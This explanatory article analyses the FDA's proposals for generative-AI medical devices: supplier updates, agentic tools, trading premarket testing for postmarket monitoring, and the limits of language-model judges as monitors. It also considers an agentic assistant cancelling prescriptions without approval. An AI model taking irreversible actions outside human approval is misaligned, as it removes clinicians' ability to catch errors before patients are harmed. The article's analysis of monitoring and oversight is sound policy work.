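Repeating the benchmark is particularly useful for detecting changes made by a supplier. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a test every night. If the report drafter made errors on 10 of 500 test scans before an unannounced update and on 25 after it, the maker would notice the next morning. But a rise from 10 to 12 could be chance, and the test wouldn't reveal a new error in a type of case missing from the 500 scans.

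A maker can also protect itself with a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available until the maker has tested the new one. The FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate supplier changes, and which changes need its permission in advance. According to Arnold & Porter, the requirements could range from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorization before each change. A change control plan could cover some of these changes, but only if the maker can foresee them.

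The agency also suggests a voluntary master file, confidential information that a foundation model's developer would send to the FDA and that device makers could refer to in their submissions with the developer's permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

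Such a file would save device makers from describing a model they know little about. But the FDA, as quoted by Innolitics, recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers may not find a few device makers worth the paperwork. Device makers could encourage filing by choosing suppliers that do it, but this works only if suppliers compete for their business. The most valuable part of the file would be the promise to announce updates, since a description of last year's model is of little use in understanding the one patients are using now.

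### Devices that carry out tasks

An agentic system plans and carries out multi-step tasks, often using other software as tools. The aftercare assistant would be agentic if it could read a patient's record, book a repeat scan and cancel a blood thinner prescription. The FDA proposes no separate rules for such systems and notes that some may not be medical devices. It asks whether their independence, their use of outside tools and the reduced opportunity for human review call for more evaluation.

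Errors can accumulate over a long task. If a task has ten steps that are each right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole task is right only about 90% of the time. Testing each step alone would make the system look safer than it is. The system may also act on a wrong result before anyone sees it.

One of the FDA's suggested tests checks whether the system stops for human approval before taking an irreversible action. Requiring approval controls the risk in individual cases without the system having to identify which of its outputs are wrong. For example, an assistant could book a scan by itself, since a needless appointment is easy to cancel, but wait for a clinician's approval before stopping a drug. Approval protects patients only if the clinician has the time and information to refuse.

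### The argument for the exchange

Innolitics makes the strongest public case for exchanging evidence before sale for monitoring afterward. Its author proposed the exchange at the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, and the firm earns money by preparing submissions and building test systems for device makers. The argument needs five premises:

1. Some uncertainty about a generative device will remain however long its maker tests it before sale.
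2. Monitoring can reduce this uncertainty at a lower cost than a larger study before sale.
3. Monitoring will find a dangerous fault before it harms many patients.
4. The maker or the FDA will then act quickly.
5. Patients gain enough from earlier access to justify the remaining harm.

There is a good case for accepting the uncertainty that remains at approval. As Innolitics argues, a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch. It can't cover later updates or questions no one thought of. Innolitics is also right that companies have to pay for these studies before they have any revenue, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company.

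Whether monitoring is the cheaper way to learn about a device depends on what the maker wants to know. Suppose 10,000 patients a month each have one conversation with the aftercare assistant, and 1% of the conversations involve an emergency. If the assistant misjudges 10% of the emergencies and tells those patients to stay home, it gives dangerous advice in 10 conversations a month, or one in 1,000.

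| Method | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---:|
| Simulated emergencies before sale | 29 |
| Random sample of real conversations after sale | 2,995 |

For dangers the maker can foresee, testing before sale is about 100 times as efficient as monitoring, because every simulated conversation can contain an emergency. Such testing also puts no patient at risk. Monitoring is better for dangers nobody foresaw, such as the assistant misunderstanding a slang word for a symptom. Letting makers postpone tests of foreseeable dangers in return for monitoring would be a mistake, even if the monitoring were excellent.

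### How many errors come first

If independent clinicians reviewed a random 2% of the real conversations, or 200 a month, they would have about an 18% chance of finding a dangerous answer in any one month. On average they would need five months to find the first, and by then the assistant would have given about 50 dangerous answers.

With more users, clinicians would find a dangerous answer sooner, but the assistant would give just as many before they did. If they review one conversation in 50, they find on average one of every 50 dangerous answers, whether the assistant has a thousand users or a million. To find a larger share, they need a larger or better-chosen sample. Suppose a program picks out the 10% of conversations that mention a warning sign, and these contain eight of the ten dangerous answers. If the clinicians review 200 of those 1,000 conversations each month, they have about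 an 80% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. They would still need some random sampling to find warning signs that the program isn't set up to detect.

The reviewers also need to recognize the error. They can tell that the assistant ignored repeated vomiting, but not that a patient with mild symptoms had a bleed. To find missed bleeds, the hospital would have to check what happened to patients the assistant told to stay home, some of whom would have gone to another hospital.

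The report drafter is easier to monitor than the assistant because a radiologist reads every scan and signs a final report that can be compared with the draft. The radiologist's review also limits the harm from a wrong draft, although a radiologist who has seen the draft may repeat its mistake. Accepting more uncertainty at approval in exchange for monitoring is therefore more defensible for the drafter. Its maker might leave some questions about rare findings to monitoring, provided it had already tested how radiologists respond to wrong drafts.

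Earlier access to the aftercare assistant would have to bring large benefits to justify accepting more uncertainty at approval. It might do so for patients who otherwise have nobody to ask at night. A hospital could get most of the same benefit with less risk by starting with a few hundred patients and having a nurse read every conversation the same day, which becomes impractical once the product is popular.

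### Language models as judges

Reviewing every output would remove the sampling problem, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind most chatbots, could do it cheaply. In the discussion paper, the FDA says that experts who grade a device's outputs should be independent of the device's maker and the model's developer, even if the expert "is itself an LLM" (quoted by Innolitics). According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether software agents could help with monitoring after sale and how to evaluate those agents.

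Innolitics suggests that a maker could have people grade 1,000 of 10,000 radiology reports and use those to prepare a language model that grades the rest. In 2024 it proposed that engineers and radiologists check the model's grades and accept the model if they agreed with more than 95% of them, with a second model as a further check.

A judge that agrees with experts on 95% of reports may still miss serious errors. Suppose 2% of the report drafter's reports contain a serious error. A judge that called every report correct would agree with the experts 98% of the time and find no errors. The maker therefore has to measure separately what share of bad reports the judge catches and what share of good ones it accepts. Among 1,000 reports, only about 20 would be bad. If the judge caught 19 of them, its sensitivity would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 99%.

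Even a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would distort the drafter's measured error rate:

| Among 10,000 reports | Judge flags an error | Judge accepts the report | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious error | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No serious error | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The error rate measured by the judge would be 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. A statistician can correct for this if the judge's error rates are known precisely, but small mistakes in those rates have large effects on the corrected estimate. If the judge's specificity were 94% and the maker assumed 95%, the corrected estimate would be about 3.1% instead of 2%.

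The same table suggests that if the judge's verdicts appeared during care, only 28% of its warnings would be right, but a radiologist who reread all 680 flagged reports would find 190 of the 200 serious errors. That would be impressive for a case-level monitor, and much better than the Stanford system achieved with missed bleeds.

A judge is unlikely to do so well during care, because it would lose its most useful source of information, an expert's report to compare with the draft. No such report exists when the draft first appears. The judge can check for contradictions, such as a bleed on the left in one sentence and on the right in the next, or for conflicts with the patient's history. It can't tell from the text alone that the drafter missed a thin bleed and wrote a fluent, consistent report of a normal scan.

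A judge that could analyze the scan would be reading the same image as the first model and, like the Stanford networks, might share some of its errors. The comparison becomes possible again once the radiologist has signed a report. The judge could then help measure how often drafts are wrong and catch some errors in time to call a patient back, but it could not catch errors that the radiologist had accepted.

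### Whether the FDA could act on the results

A maker has to satisfy the FDA before selling a device, but once it is on sale, the agency usually has to find the problem and justify its response. If monitoring gives an unclear result, the device stays on the market, whereas an unclear result in a premarket study might have kept it off. A company that agreed to monitoring in exchange for less premarket testing would therefore benefit from unclear monitoring data.

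Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order postmarket surveillance of a class II or III device whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Section 518 lets it order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death. But a gradual rise in bad advice from the aftercare assistant might not meet that standard until the evidence was strong, and gathering that evidence takes time.

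The FDA generally can't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device without a special control, and generative functions may reach the market by that route. According to Innolitics, the FDA granted 510(k) clearance in December 2025 to UpDoc, which uses a language model for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive wrote after the August paper that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc wasn't yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive didn't count it because its advice follows a fixed protocol.

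Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers, while its ideas for testing before sale seem to fit the existing system. For example, the quality system rules call for new verification after a design change, but a generative device can drift without one. A stronger version of the exchange would make authorization expire after, say, two years unless monitoring showed good results. That would put the burden of proof back on the maker but would probably need an act of Congress.

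The FDA has already said, in guidance on the benefits and risks of devices, that data collected after sale might allow it to authorize a device when questions about effectiveness remain. Lenz writes that, in her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. This is one firm's impression, and the firm mostly sees the process from the applicants' side. The FDA's refusal in April 2026 to exempt Harrison.ai's types of radiology software from 510(k) review is consistent with that impression, though the software wasn't generative.

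There is also pressure to shorten testing. When the FDA announced the discussion paper, it linked the work to the Trump administration's priority of using AI to bring medical products to market faster. Shortening testing before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterward would serve that aim immediately, but the monitoring needed to limit any harm doesn't yet exist.

### The comments

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

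Industry generally wants flexibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using them as a new classification system. It also worries that, with sharp boundaries on the grid, a small difference in how a maker describes a device could greatly change the maker's obligations. And it argues that a function isn't necessarily riskier just because a patient uses it. A tool that gives patients information to discuss at a later appointment differs from one that tells them to change a dose today. That distinction is reasonable, but the aftercare assistant belongs with the second tool, because no clinician reviews its advice before the patient decides what to do.

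The device association AdvaMed had already told the FDA that the agency's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

Groups representing clinicians and hospitals argue that technology companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools and should be responsible for the tools' safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association calls for oversight in proportion to risk. In June it adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight (Physicians Practice, 2026, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*). Holding makers responsible is in some tension with physician oversight, because if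 physicians keep the final decision, makers will argue that physicians should also keep some of the liability.

Hospitals have nevertheless shown interest in a version of the exchange. Before the August paper, according to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association suggested that makers could submit detailed monitoring plans, with additional controls where appropriate, in return for a simpler clearance process. This would suit hospitals best if makers also paid for the monitoring. In a letter it published, the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, had told the FDA that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools and how.

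In response to the FDA's 2025 request about real-world performance, patients asked for stronger reporting after devices are sold, while device companies opposed new requirements, MedTech Dive reported. At the 2024 advisory meeting, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano said that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know if AI had played a part in their care, according to MedTech Dive. She also wanted patients to have a structured way to give feedback.

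Her request matters to the exchange because, if the FDA authorizes devices with less evidence, their first users take on more of the risk and may be the only people who know that the advice was wrong. A patient who stayed home because the aftercare assistant told her to can report what happened only if she knows that the assistant was an AI device and where to send the report.
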